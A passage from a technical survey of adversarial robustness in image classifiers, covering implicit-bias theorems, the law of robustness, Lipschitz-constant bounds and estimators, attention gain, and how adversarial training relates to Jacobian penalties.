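For a linear classifier without a bias, the true minimum also puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that a hidden layer can break this link. In their simplest example, the training examples are d perpendicular vectors of length √d, half of them with label 1 and half with label −1. They compare two networks, each with one hidden unit per example and output weights equal to the labels:

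- In the first network, hidden unit j has weights 2xⱼ/d and bias −1. Only one unit is on at each training example, and changing the label requires a perturbation of length √d/2.
- In the second network, hidden unit j has weights xⱼ/d and no bias. It gives the same outputs at the training examples with smaller weights. But each example now sits exactly at the point where all the other units switch on, so a small step can turn on every unit of the opposite class at once. A step of length √2 reaches the boundary.

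With d = 784, the number of pixels in a handwritten digit, these distances are 14 and 1.4. Margin maximisation prefers the second network.

The spectral norms also rank these networks in the wrong order. The first network's hidden layer has spectral norm 2/√d and its output layer has √d, so the product bound is 2. The second network's bound is 1. Both bounds equal the true Lipschitz constants, because an input with large positive components along all the training examples turns on every hidden unit. In the first network, this happens only far from the data, and the network's gain near the data is only 2/√d. A penalty on spectral norms or on the global Lipschitz constant would therefore favour the fragile network over the robust one.

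Vardi and colleagues' general theorem covers m training examples of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to each other, with a fixed share of each label. For every network of any width that satisfies the KKT conditions, a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/m) changes the label the network assigns to each training example. Its direction is the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones, with the sign depending on the label of the example being attacked. If m is proportional to d, which requires almost exactly perpendicular examples, this bound stays constant as d grows. For random examples, the theorem allows m to be about √d, and the bound is then about d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Yet a network with at least m hidden units can classify the same examples correctly and tolerate perturbations of order √d.

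Because the perturbation depends only on the training examples, it fools every network that this kind of training could converge to. This is one of the few theorems that explain transfer, though only between networks with one hidden layer that were trained on the same data.

The theorem applies only to training examples, not new inputs, and only when there are fewer examples than dimensions. In experiments with random data, Vardi and colleagues used up to d^1.5 examples, with d between 100 and 1,000, and trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. Perturbations along a single direction still changed the label of every example whose margin was within 10% of the smallest, and these made up at least 92% of the examples. The perturbation length needed remained well below √d. Varying the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

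### Clusters and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs. The data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 spreads the inputs around them. Given at least k(ln d)² training examples and a large enough d, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions classifies new inputs accurately. But if each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/k) changes the network's label for almost every new input. Again, a more robust network exists, whose labels change only under perturbations longer than √d/8.

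The reason is easiest to see in the linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the centres times their labels, divided by d. Its output at a typical input is about 1 or −1, but it responds to movement towards any of the k centres, so its gradient has length about √(k/d). A robust network uses a separate hidden unit for each cluster and, near a given input, responds only to the centre of that input's cluster, so its gradient there has length of order 1/√d. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU network, although it isn't linear, shares the linear classifier's sensitivity to all k directions. With 100 clusters, this makes it about ten times less robust than the network with separate units, ignoring constant factors.

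If σ = 1/√d, each cluster has a radius of about 1, and different clusters are about √d apart. The trained network and the nearest-point classifier both label new inputs correctly, but only the nearest-point classifier requires a perturbation of order √d to change its label. This supports Gao and colleagues' comparison for data with a known, simple geometry.

However, the clusters must be very far apart for the theorem to apply. In 150,528 dimensions, 100 clusters with exactly perpendicular centres satisfy its conditions only if σ is below about 0.008, while a typical entry of a centre has size 1. Classes of photographs are not nearly this well separated. The theorem also does not cover deeper networks or training that stops early.

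### Directions that training leaves unchanged

Gradient descent leaves a network's first-layer weights at their initial values in directions where the data don't vary, as it does with the linear models trained on enlarged images. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyze the consequences for data that lie exactly in a (d − ℓ)-dimensional linear subspace. Each hidden unit's weights then keep their random initial component perpendicular to the subspace.

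Melamed and colleagues study networks with m hidden units, train only the first layer, and initialise its weights with variance 1/d. At any input in the subspace where k hidden units are on, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For instance, 98 of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 images account for 90% of their variance. If the images lay exactly in that subspace and half the units were on, this lower bound would be 0.49. The typical value would be about 0.7, nearly the same as the full gradient of a random ReLU network. In these directions, the trained network keeps the sensitivity it had before training.

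A large gradient doesn't prove that a nearby adversarial example exists, so they prove that separately. A perturbation perpendicular to the subspace changes the label, and its length is at most

8√2 |N(x)| (m/k′) √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units that push the output towards the other label. If k′/m and ℓ/d are fixed fractions, this is a constant times |N(x)|. Inputs with entries of typical size 1 have length √d, and Melamed and colleagues argue that |N(x)| stays much smaller than that for training points with the smallest margin, because the loss gradient nearly vanishes once the margin is large. The direction is again the same for every input, up to its sign.

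The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With ℓ = 2,974, as in the CIFAR-10 example, this allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to their proof technique. The assumption that the data lie exactly in a subspace matters more for real data. Images vary a little in the remaining directions, so training changes the weights there, though perhaps slowly.

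The analysis suggests two remedies. The first is to initialise the weights with variance of order 1/d² instead of 1/d, which reduces the perpendicular gradient to at most 1/√d. If the output has a typical size of 1, the perturbation then has to be of order √d. The second is to add a penalty of ½λ times the squared length of the weights. With step size η, this multiplies the unused component by 1 − ηλ at every step. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, reaching the same bound for CIFAR-10 images would take about 87,000 steps.

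Melamed and colleagues projected handwritten digits onto a 32-dimensional subspace and trained three-layer networks on them. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made attacks harder when the perturbation could point in any direction or had to be perpendicular to the subspace, but had almost no effect on attacks restricted to the subspace. Using smaller initial weights reduces the classifier's gain in directions it doesn't need, but doesn't change how it uses the directions in which the data vary.

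### How many parameters a smooth fit requires

Network size can also limit robustness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered functions with p adjustable parameters that fit n noisy data points in d dimensions. The inputs have a length of about 1, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. Let σ² be the average variance of the label at a given input. The law states that, with high probability, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

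(ε/σ) √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors.

The main assumption about the inputs is isoperimetry, which here means that smooth functions are nearly constant on most of the data. For a function f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more must be at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Gaussian inputs, points spread evenly over a sphere, and mixtures of a limited number of such distributions all satisfy this condition.

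The argument is short if the labels are random and equal to 1 or −1. A smooth function can't be near 1 on a large share of the inputs and near −1 on another large share, so at least one of the two values has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). A function chosen in advance therefore fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a class with p parameters of limited size contains about exp(p) functions, up to small differences. The probability that any of them fits all the labels is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

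Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n points in d dimensions, but a smooth fit needs about nd. With p = n parameters, the Lipschitz constant L is at least of order √d, so a margin of 1 can guarantee an unchanged label only up to a distance of order 1/√d. With p = nd, the lower bound on L no longer grows with d. Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law is nearly the best possible. If the training points are well separated, a function can place a smooth bump of the right height at each one, which takes n(d + 1) parameters and keeps L constant.

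Bubeck and Sellke tentatively compare their law with earlier experiments on adversarial training. For handwritten digits, robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the 60,000 training images effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions instead of 784, their law gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters. A similar estimate for ImageNet is 10 to 100 billion, while the networks that researchers had trained robustly by then had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative because they depend on guesses about the effective dimension and the noise.

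The law gives only a necessary condition for smoothness. Frei and colleagues' theorem holds at any width, so extra parameters alone don't lead training to a robust solution. The law also bounds only the steepest slope anywhere, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. The law doesn't identify which directions are steep.

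The bound assumes label noise, but many image datasets have few wrong labels, and without noise a small network might fit the data with a smooth function. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of the task as if it were noise, but that is an interpretation, not part of the proof. The bound also does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. Finally, real images may not satisfy the isoperimetry assumption, although *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) extended such laws to other distributions.

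The law also requires the parameters to be at most polynomially large in n and d. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that ReLU networks with one hidden layer don't need this limit when the inputs are Gaussian or spherical. A network with m hidden units and weights of any size must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. A ReLU changes the network's slope abruptly where it switches on, and changes at different places can't cancel. If the Lipschitz constant is L, the slope can't jump by more than 2L, so a network with a small Lipschitz constant can't have large weights on units that switch on at different places. The paper also shows that 2n hidden units are enough to fit well-separated points in high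 dimensions with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n.

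## Measurements of how much trained networks amplify perturbations

Proofs for trained networks cover only simple architectures, so researchers measure how much large networks amplify perturbations. They compute upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant because they can't compute it exactly.

The largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over a set of images is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and the product bound is an upper bound. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) tracks both bounds through training and defines an "effective" Lipschitz constant, the largest gain on or near realistic inputs. The effective constant is more relevant to adversarial examples than the global one, since an attack starts from a real image and stays close to it.

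### How close the lower bound comes

Khromov and Singh first tested the lower and upper bounds on a problem small enough to search thoroughly. They drew 45 points from three overlapping classes in the plane and trained a network with two hidden layers until it classified all of them correctly. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points gave a lower bound of 135.8, and the product bound gave an upper bound of 389.1. They then evaluated the Jacobian at a million points across the region and found a maximum norm of 144.2. The lower bound was 6% below this maximum, and the upper bound was 2.7 times as large as it. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, which ran close to the training points.

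Researchers cannot thoroughly search the space of images for the largest Jacobian norm, so they looked where large norms seemed likely. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, they took the 1,000 training images with the largest norms and averaged them in pairs. The norms at these averaged images were larger, but by a factor of less than two. In six small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, perturbing the training images adversarially changed the largest norm by at most 6% and lowered it in three of the six networks.

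These searches could still miss a narrow steep region. Scaman and Virmaux trained a ten-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits and used the dataset to find a lower bound of 38 on its Lipschitz constant. Simulated annealing, a random search that could try inputs outside the dataset, reached 108. The steeper inputs may look nothing like digits. If so, the lower bound from the dataset can be close to the effective constant even though it is well below the global one.

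The lower bound also takes a lot of computation. For ResNet50, each Jacobian is a 1,000 × 150,528 matrix, and evaluating one for every ImageNet training image takes almost as much computation as training the network. Khromov and Singh therefore used 200,000 images. They estimated the resulting error on ResNet18, where the maximum over a random subset of that size averaged 249, 11% below the value for the full training set.

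### Tighter upper bounds

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. They used a network with two weight layers, whose Jacobian is W₂DW₁. For suitable weights, finding the on-off pattern D that gives the largest norm amounts to maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

SeqLip, their layer-by-layer search over on-off patterns, can try every pattern if a layer has at most about 20 units. For larger layers, it uses gradient ascent. The table below compares SeqLip with the product bound and with the largest gain that any search found.

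| Network | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest gain found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, two inputs | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 10 layers, two inputs | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| 4 convolutional layers, digits | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 10 convolutional layers, digits | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 108 |

For networks with two inputs, a grid search comes very close to the true Lipschitz constant. Going from four to ten layers multiplied that constant by 2.6 and the product bound by 583. The average factors per added layer were 1.17 and 2.9. Amplification compounded with depth, but far more slowly than the product of the layers' spectral norms.

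Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that SeqLip's gradient search can miss the worst pattern, so its result may fall below the true constant. Their method, LipSDP, gives a guaranteed upper bound. It uses the fact that if a ReLU's input changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each hidden unit's inequality by a nonnegative weight, adds the results, and finds the smallest Lipschitz bound that follows from the sum. Finding this bound is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to its global optimum.

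The function |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), for which the product bound is 2, shows how this works. Suppose x changes by d and the outputs of the two hidden units change by b₁ and b₂. The ReLU property gives b₁(d − b₁) ≥ 0 and b₂(−d − b₂) ≥ 0. Expanding the brackets confirms that

d² − (b₁ + b₂)² = (d − b₁ + b₂)² + 2b₁(d − b₁) + 2b₂(−d − b₂).

No term on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most |d|. LipSDP therefore finds the exact constant, 1.

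With one weight per hidden unit, LipSDP took 12 minutes for a network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 units. It took about as long for a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each, but only because Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the bounds for the pieces. Multiplying them brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

For networks with five hidden layers that read handwritten digits with over 97% accuracy, LipSDP's bounds were lower than SeqLip's and close to ‖W_L ⋯ W₁‖, the gain the network would have if every hidden unit were on. Fazlyab and colleagues treat this gain as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and conclude that LipSDP is almost exact. That only follows if some input turns on every unit, which isn't guaranteed. For the earlier example max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1), the formula gives 2, but the Lipschitz constant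 is 1. LipSDP's bound also can't be lower than the formula's value, because the ReLU property always allows b = a, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Some of the looseness in published bounds comes from the constants assumed for activation functions. Scaman and Virmaux list a constant of 1 for the sigmoid function, an S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, but Luo and colleagues prove that the exact value is ¼. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of ¼ multiplies the product bound by 4¹⁰, about a million.

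### Three estimates for AlexNet

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, estimated the Lipschitz constant of AlexNet's five convolutional layers in three ways.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Product bound | 2,510 |
| Largest Jacobian norm at 500 photographs | 1.44 |
| Largest ratio of output distance to input distance, over a million pairs of photographs | 0.0073 |

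These numbers are for pixel values from 0 to 255. With pixel values from 0 to 1, all three would be 255 times as large, and the Jacobian figure would be about 367. Constants from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing the pixel scale.

Zou and colleagues attribute the gap between the product bound and the ratio for pairs to misaligned singular vectors and to the ReLU and max-pooling layers, which tend to bring vectors closer together. Removing the ReLUs raised the largest ratio 12-fold for AlexNet and about 23,000-fold for GoogLeNet, from 0.048 to 1,100. GoogLeNet's ratio was still far below its product bound of nearly 10¹³.

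The Jacobian estimate is about 200 times as large as the ratio for pairs. One reason is that the line between two photographs rarely points along the direction the network amplifies most. Another is that photographs are far apart, and the strongest amplification occurs only close to each image. When Zou and colleagues moved away from an image along the Jacobian's top singular vector, the output change per unit of distance came close to the Jacobian norm only for very small steps.

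Jacobian norms also varied between images, from about 0.2 to 1.6. Attacks work on nearly every image, so an explanation of vulnerability has to account for the typical norm, not just the largest. Khromov and Singh found that in residual networks for CIFAR-10 the distribution of norms has a long upper tail, so the networks are fairly smooth around most images and much steeper around a few.

### How the gain changes during training

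Khromov and Singh trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a dataset of ten classes in which each input has 40 numbers. With 256 hidden units, the lower bound on the network's gain grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound grew 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. Even a very wide network therefore ends up far from its random initialization, so results for random weights can't be used to predict its gain after training.

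In networks with two to five hidden layers of 64 units, the lower bound before training fell roughly as depth to the power −2.5, but after training it grew roughly as the square of the depth.

For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the product upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, and by the end of training it was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. Khromov and Singh fitted power laws to both bounds over the last 30 of the 90 epochs (passes through the training data). In these fits, the upper bound grew about 19-fold and the lower bound grew by about 22%. The product bound is therefore a poor guide even to trends in such a network.

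A network's gain can grow without the network becoming easier to fool. An untrained network gives nearly the same outputs for every class, so it must become steeper to separate them. The usual cross-entropy loss also keeps falling as the logits grow, and larger logits raise both the gain and the margins. Khromov and Singh don't report margins, but they applied the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, to the output of a trained network. This greatly reduced the lower bound, so much of the growth was probably in the scale of the logits. Scale can't explain all of the growth, because the gain also grew when they trained networks with a squared-error loss, which pulls the outputs towards fixed targets of 0 and 1.

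The gain also depends on network size. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the largest Jacobian norm rose from 148 with 5 channels in the first layer to 756 with 10, then fell to 106 with 40. Both the norm and the test loss peak near the size at which the network has as many parameters as there are training images. Beyond that size, adding parameters made the function smoother, which Bubeck and Sellke's law allows but doesn't guarantee.

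### Where in the network perturbations grow

Random noise inside a trained network tends to fade. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The norm of the noise was 10% of the norm of the layer's normal input. Its size relative to the normal activations fell rapidly in the layers above.

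They explain this with a calculation for a single matrix M. The gain of noise depends on all the singular values, most of which may be small, while the gain of the signal can be much larger if the signal lies mostly along the top singular vectors. For instance, if M has 1,000 inputs, one singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.5, noise has a typical gain of 0.59. If the signal has a gain of 5, noise that starts at 10% of the signal's length ends at 1.2% of the signal's output length. A perturbation of the same starting length along the top singular vector ends at 20%.

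In this example, the direction that amplifies an attack most also carries much of the signal, so lowering the top singular value would shrink the margin too.

A large difference between random and adversarial gains isn't by itself evidence of an unusual spectrum. A classifier with 1,000 logits has a Jacobian with at most 1,000 nonzero singular values. If its input has 150,528 entries, the largest gain is at least √(150,528/1,000) ≈ 12.3 times the root-mean-square gain of random noise, even when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

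Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, tracked adversarial and random perturbations through ResNet-110, a CIFAR-10 network with three stages of 18 residual blocks each. They computed the adversarial perturbations with the fast gradient sign method and scaled the random noise to the same length. In the first two stages, both kinds mostly grew, and the adversarial ones grew faster. In the third stage, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply towards the end.

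This jump doesn't appear in the spectra of the individual blocks. In most blocks, a large share of the singular values equal 1 because the block adds its input to the output of its inner layers. When Rothauge and colleagues multiplied that added input by a constant, this cluster of singular values moved to the constant. The spectra were also almost the same for different images. The number of singular values above 1 fell slightly from the early blocks to the late ones, so the late blocks had fewer directions in which a perturbation could grow. The adversarial perturbations still grew there because, unlike random perturbations, they had become closely aligned with the top singular vector of the final block.

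In these results, perturbations grow most near the output, but this may not be specific to attacks. The network separates the classes in its last blocks, so any change of label has to show up there, including one caused by replacing a cat with a dog. Testing whether the growth is specific to attacks would require tracking the difference between natural images of two classes through the same blocks. The measurements also cover only ten images.

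Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found the same growth while trying to remove perturbations. They trained two denoising networks to clean attacked photographs before Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, labelled them. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs was 76.7%. The table shows the results for attacks that changed each pixel by at most four brightness steps.

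| Treatment | Average distance from the original image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0177 | 14.5% |
| U-net denoiser | 0.0140 | 20.0% |
| Autoencoder denoiser | 0.0359 | 51.4% |

For attacks of up to 16 steps, the U-net removed over 60% of the perturbation, but the classifier's accuracy on the resulting images stayed at about 14%. Liao and colleagues attribute this to "error amplification", in which the small remaining perturbation grows from layer to layer until it is large near the output.

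The autoencoder result is harder to explain by the size of the error alone. Its images were twice as far from the originals as the attacked ones, yet accuracy more than tripled, so the error's direction mattered more than its size. The autoencoder had presumably replaced the adversarial component with a larger error that the classifier doesn't amplify. The attacks were computed without knowledge of the denoisers, so the 51.4% accuracy doesn't show how well the autoencoder would do against an attacker who knew about it.

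### Predicting the smallest successful attack

If a network is nearly linear around an image, DeepFool's formula for linear classifiers predicts the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification. The formula divides the gap between the current class's logit and a rival's by the length of that gap's gradient, then takes the smallest ratio over all rivals. The true length is greater than predicted if the gradient shrinks on the way to the decision boundary, and smaller if it grows.

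Several measurements suggest that the prediction is roughly right for small perturbations. Tsuzuku and colleagues' estimates of local Lipschitz constants gave safe distances within a factor of two of the lengths of successful attacks. Khromov and Singh attacked the training images of their six CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of length up to 0.5. In every network, the largest gain from any attack was 80% to 83% of the largest Jacobian norm. The two maxima may come from different images, but the attacks did reach gains close to the limit that the Jacobian sets for tiny perturbations.

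The linear approximation is less accurate over longer distances. Zou and colleagues moved each of 50 photographs along its top singular vector until AlexNet's label changed. The steps were around 1,000 long, which is about 2.5 brightness steps per pixel value or 1% of the length of the image vector. At that distance, the gain was much smaller than the Jacobian norm at the original photograph, so assuming the full norm throughout would have underestimated the distance needed to change the label. The singular directions were still useful, since most random steps of the same length left the label unchanged.

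In 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues based a widely used robustness score, CLEVER, on the same ratio. They sample gradients at random points around an image, use extreme value theory to estimate the largest gradient in the neighbourhood, and divide the logit gap by it. This needs much less computation than LipSDP and works for large networks, but as Fazlyab and colleagues note, sampled gradients don't guarantee an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant. The score can therefore exceed the true distance to the boundary.

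An extreme case is a classifier that first rounds every pixel to one of a few levels. Its output is constant between the rounding thresholds, so its gradient is zero at almost every sampled point. The estimated safe distance is therefore infinite, but a small change that pushes many pixels over a threshold can still flip the label. Milder versions of this problem can arise whenever a defence hides the gradient without moving the decision boundary.

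Determining whether the gradient's size or its direction is the cause requires examining where the gradient points. Even an accurate prediction can't distinguish the two, because the gradient is large relative to the logit gap in both cases.

### Self-attention and vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, where the weights come from applying softmax to dot products between tokens. Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and a small example shows why.

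Take three tokens with one entry each, x₁ = 0, x₂ = t and x₃ = −t, and leave out the learned weight matrices. In the average that replaces the first token, the weight on token xⱼ is proportional to exp(x₁xⱼ). At x₁ = 0 all three weights are ⅓, and the average is 0. If x₁ increases by a small amount δ, the weight on t rises by about tδ/3 and the weight on −t falls by the same amount. This moves the average by 2t²δ/3, and the change in the first token itself adds another δ/3. The gain is therefore

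(1 + 2t²)/3,

which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. Softmax on its own is harmless: Luo and colleagues prove that its exact Lipschitz constant is ½, correcting an earlier value of 1. The gain is unbounded because a small change in the weights shifts the average between tokens that can be arbitrarily far apart.

If tokens have length at most R, the bound on the gain grows like R². Many vision transformers limit the tokens' length by normalising each one before attention, which means subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. This makes a global bound possible in principle, but the division can strongly amplify differences when a token's entries are almost equal. Software typically adds 10⁻⁵ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so a single normalisation can have a gain of up to about 316. A transformer with 12 blocks usually has 24 normalisations,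 which together would contribute a factor of about 10⁶⁰ to a product bound.

Khromov and Singh therefore report only lower bounds for vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, these bounds rose and then fell as the networks got wider, much as they did for convolutional networks, and peaked near the size at which the number of parameters matches the number of training images.

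## Tests of whether attacks follow the dominant singular vectors

If networks are vulnerable because they amplify some directions too much, successful perturbations should point along the directions that the Jacobian stretches most. Researchers have checked this for attacks on single images and for universal perturbations, each of which fools a network on many images.

### Iterative attacks as power iteration

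Roth and colleagues showed that an iterative gradient attack performs nearly the same calculation as power iteration. Suppose the attacker tries only to change the logits as much as possible, so the loss is ‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖. Close to x this equals ‖Jr‖, where J is the Jacobian at x, and its gradient with respect to r points along JᵀJr, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. If the attacker replaces r with this gradient, rescaled to length ε, each step is

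r ← ε JᵀJr / ‖JᵀJr‖,

which is power iteration on J. The attacker never needs to write J out, because a forward pass through the network gives Jr and a backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ.

The top singular vector dominates sooner when the gap between the two largest singular values is wider. Ten steps raise the ratio of the first component to the second about 315-fold if those values are 4 and 3, but only 2.8-fold if they are 4 and 3.8.

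The theorem extends this to training. It states that adversarial training is equivalent to adding a penalty on the norm of J at each training image, under three conditions:

- Every input within ε of x has the same pattern of active and inactive units as x, so J is constant there.
- The step size tends to infinity. The attacker returns to the nearest allowed point after each step, so a huge step erases the previous perturbation and keeps only the new gradient's direction.
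- The attacker's loss is a norm of the difference between the original and perturbed logits.

The two methods then take identical steps, and the penalty is proportional to ε‖J‖. The theorem allows the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm for the perturbation and for the logits, and ‖J‖ is the largest gain in the chosen norms. With ℓ2 for both, ‖J‖ is the spectral norm. With an ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation and an ℓ2 norm on the logits, computing the largest gain is NP-hard, so both methods may stop at the same point before reaching the maximum.

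### Attacks that aim at the label

A norm loss increases with the size of any change in the logits, whether or not the label changes. In the earlier two-input example with weight rows (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), power iteration converges to the first axis, and moving the input along that axis never changes the label.

Attackers usually maximise the cross-entropy loss instead, as Roth and colleagues did in their experiments. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits, g, equals the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. An ℓ2 attack steps along Jᵀg. With two classes, g always lowers one logit and raises the other by the same amount, so the attack in the example moves along the second axis from its first step. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of networks that predict brain responses to images, also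 distinguishes the top singular vector from an attack on a single output.

Cross-entropy attacks still tend to lean towards the top singular vectors, because

Jᵀg = σ₁(u₁·g)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·g)v₂ + …

Multiplying g by Jᵀ once scales its component along each output direction uᵢ by the corresponding singular value. Suppose one singular value is 4, nine others are 1, and g has equal components along all ten output directions. The attack still has a cosine of 4/√(16 + 9) = 0.8 with v₁. Following a gradient therefore produces some alignment by itself, and a measurement is informative only if it exceeds this baseline.

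### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network in several ways. They set the attack size ε to the smallest value at which attacks fooled the ordinary network on almost every image, which was 1.75 in ℓ2 norm and 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm. Each attack took ten steps of length ε/5. They tuned the strength of each of the two penalties so that accuracy on unaltered images roughly matched the adversarially trained network's. The table gives the results for the ℓ2 versions.

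| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Singular values of the Jacobian | Robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | Large | Low |
| Adversarial | 83.6% | Much smaller | High |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm at each image | 84.6% | Much smaller | As high as with adversarial training |
| Penalty on each layer's spectral norm | 81.5% | Almost as in ordinary training | Little better than with ordinary training |

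The singular values come from the Jacobian of the last hidden layer, computed for 200 test images and their attacked versions. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) also found that adversarial training shrinks the Jacobian in networks that classify handwritten digits.

In all four networks, the attacks aligned most strongly with the top singular vector and progressively less with lower-ranked ones. The same attacks did not align this way with the singular vectors of a random network. This control rules out that attacks align with the singular vectors of every network, but it doesn't account for the weighting by Jᵀ. A stricter control would compare the attacks with Jᵀg for randomly chosen g.

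However, the attacks' alignment with the top singular vector fell as the perturbations grew. It was also weaker in the ordinary network than in the adversarially trained one. The ordinary network was the easiest to fool, yet it was one of the two networks with the weakest alignment.

This is probably because J changes as the perturbation grows. In the adversarially trained network and the one with the Jacobian penalty, the linear approximation stayed accurate up to the ε used in training. In the ordinary network, it became inaccurate much sooner, and the top singular value became large near the image. The theorem's assumption of a constant J therefore holds better for the robust networks than for the ordinary ones, whose vulnerability needs explaining.

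Even in robust networks, the Jacobian J need not stay constant during an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measured the cosine between loss gradients at successive attack steps. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.76 for a network adversarially trained with ε = 0.1, but only 0.20 for one trained with ε = 0.2. If J had stayed constant, the gradient could have changed direction only because the predicted probabilities changed.

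### What the matching robustness implies

Roth and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty, and could gradually substitute one for the other. In a larger residual network, the two methods were again equally robust and had similar accuracy on unaltered images (91.8% and 91.3%). These results suggest that much of the benefit of adversarial training comes from lowering the gain near the data.

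Roth and colleagues' results don't show that excessive gain was the original fault. Training with either objective can also change which features the network uses, and that change could reduce the Jacobian norm. The paper does not report margins, so the singular values don't show how much the gain fell relative to the margins.

The comparison with the layer penalty is more informative, since that penalty lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points and added almost no robustness. Estimating the layers' spectral norms with ten rounds of power iteration per training step instead of one didn't help. The layer penalty lowers the product bound, which covers the whole input space. Roth and colleagues point out that an ideal classifier would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes, so its global Lipschitz constant would be large even though its gain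 near real images was tiny. In their measurements, adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty made the pattern of active units more stable around test images, but not around random points in the input space.

They also use the theorem to explain why training on one-step attacks fails against iterative ones. A one-step attack performs one round of power iteration, which seldom finds the top singular vector. This explanation fits attacks that use a norm loss. With cross-entropy, extra steps help little while J is constant, so changes in J more likely explain the failure. By their argument, penalising the input gradient should also work poorly, but a Swin Transformer trained with such a penalty came close to the robustness of the best adversarial training.

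### What stronger attacks might change

Roth and colleagues limited the attacks to ten steps to save computation, and they report that their conclusions also held with more steps. Stronger attacks could still lower the robust accuracy of every network. The equality between adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty is the result they would be most likely to overturn, because a penalty that mainly hides the gradient could make these attacks fail where stronger ones would succeed.

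A stronger attack may also target a different class. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) ranks target classes by the network's confidence in them, adjusted for the length of each class's row in the Jacobian. Its attack succeeds more often than the previous best one and runs five times faster. The class it selects may be reachable by a small perturbation along a direction with a moderate singular value, so stronger attacks could align less with v₁ than the ten-step attacks did.

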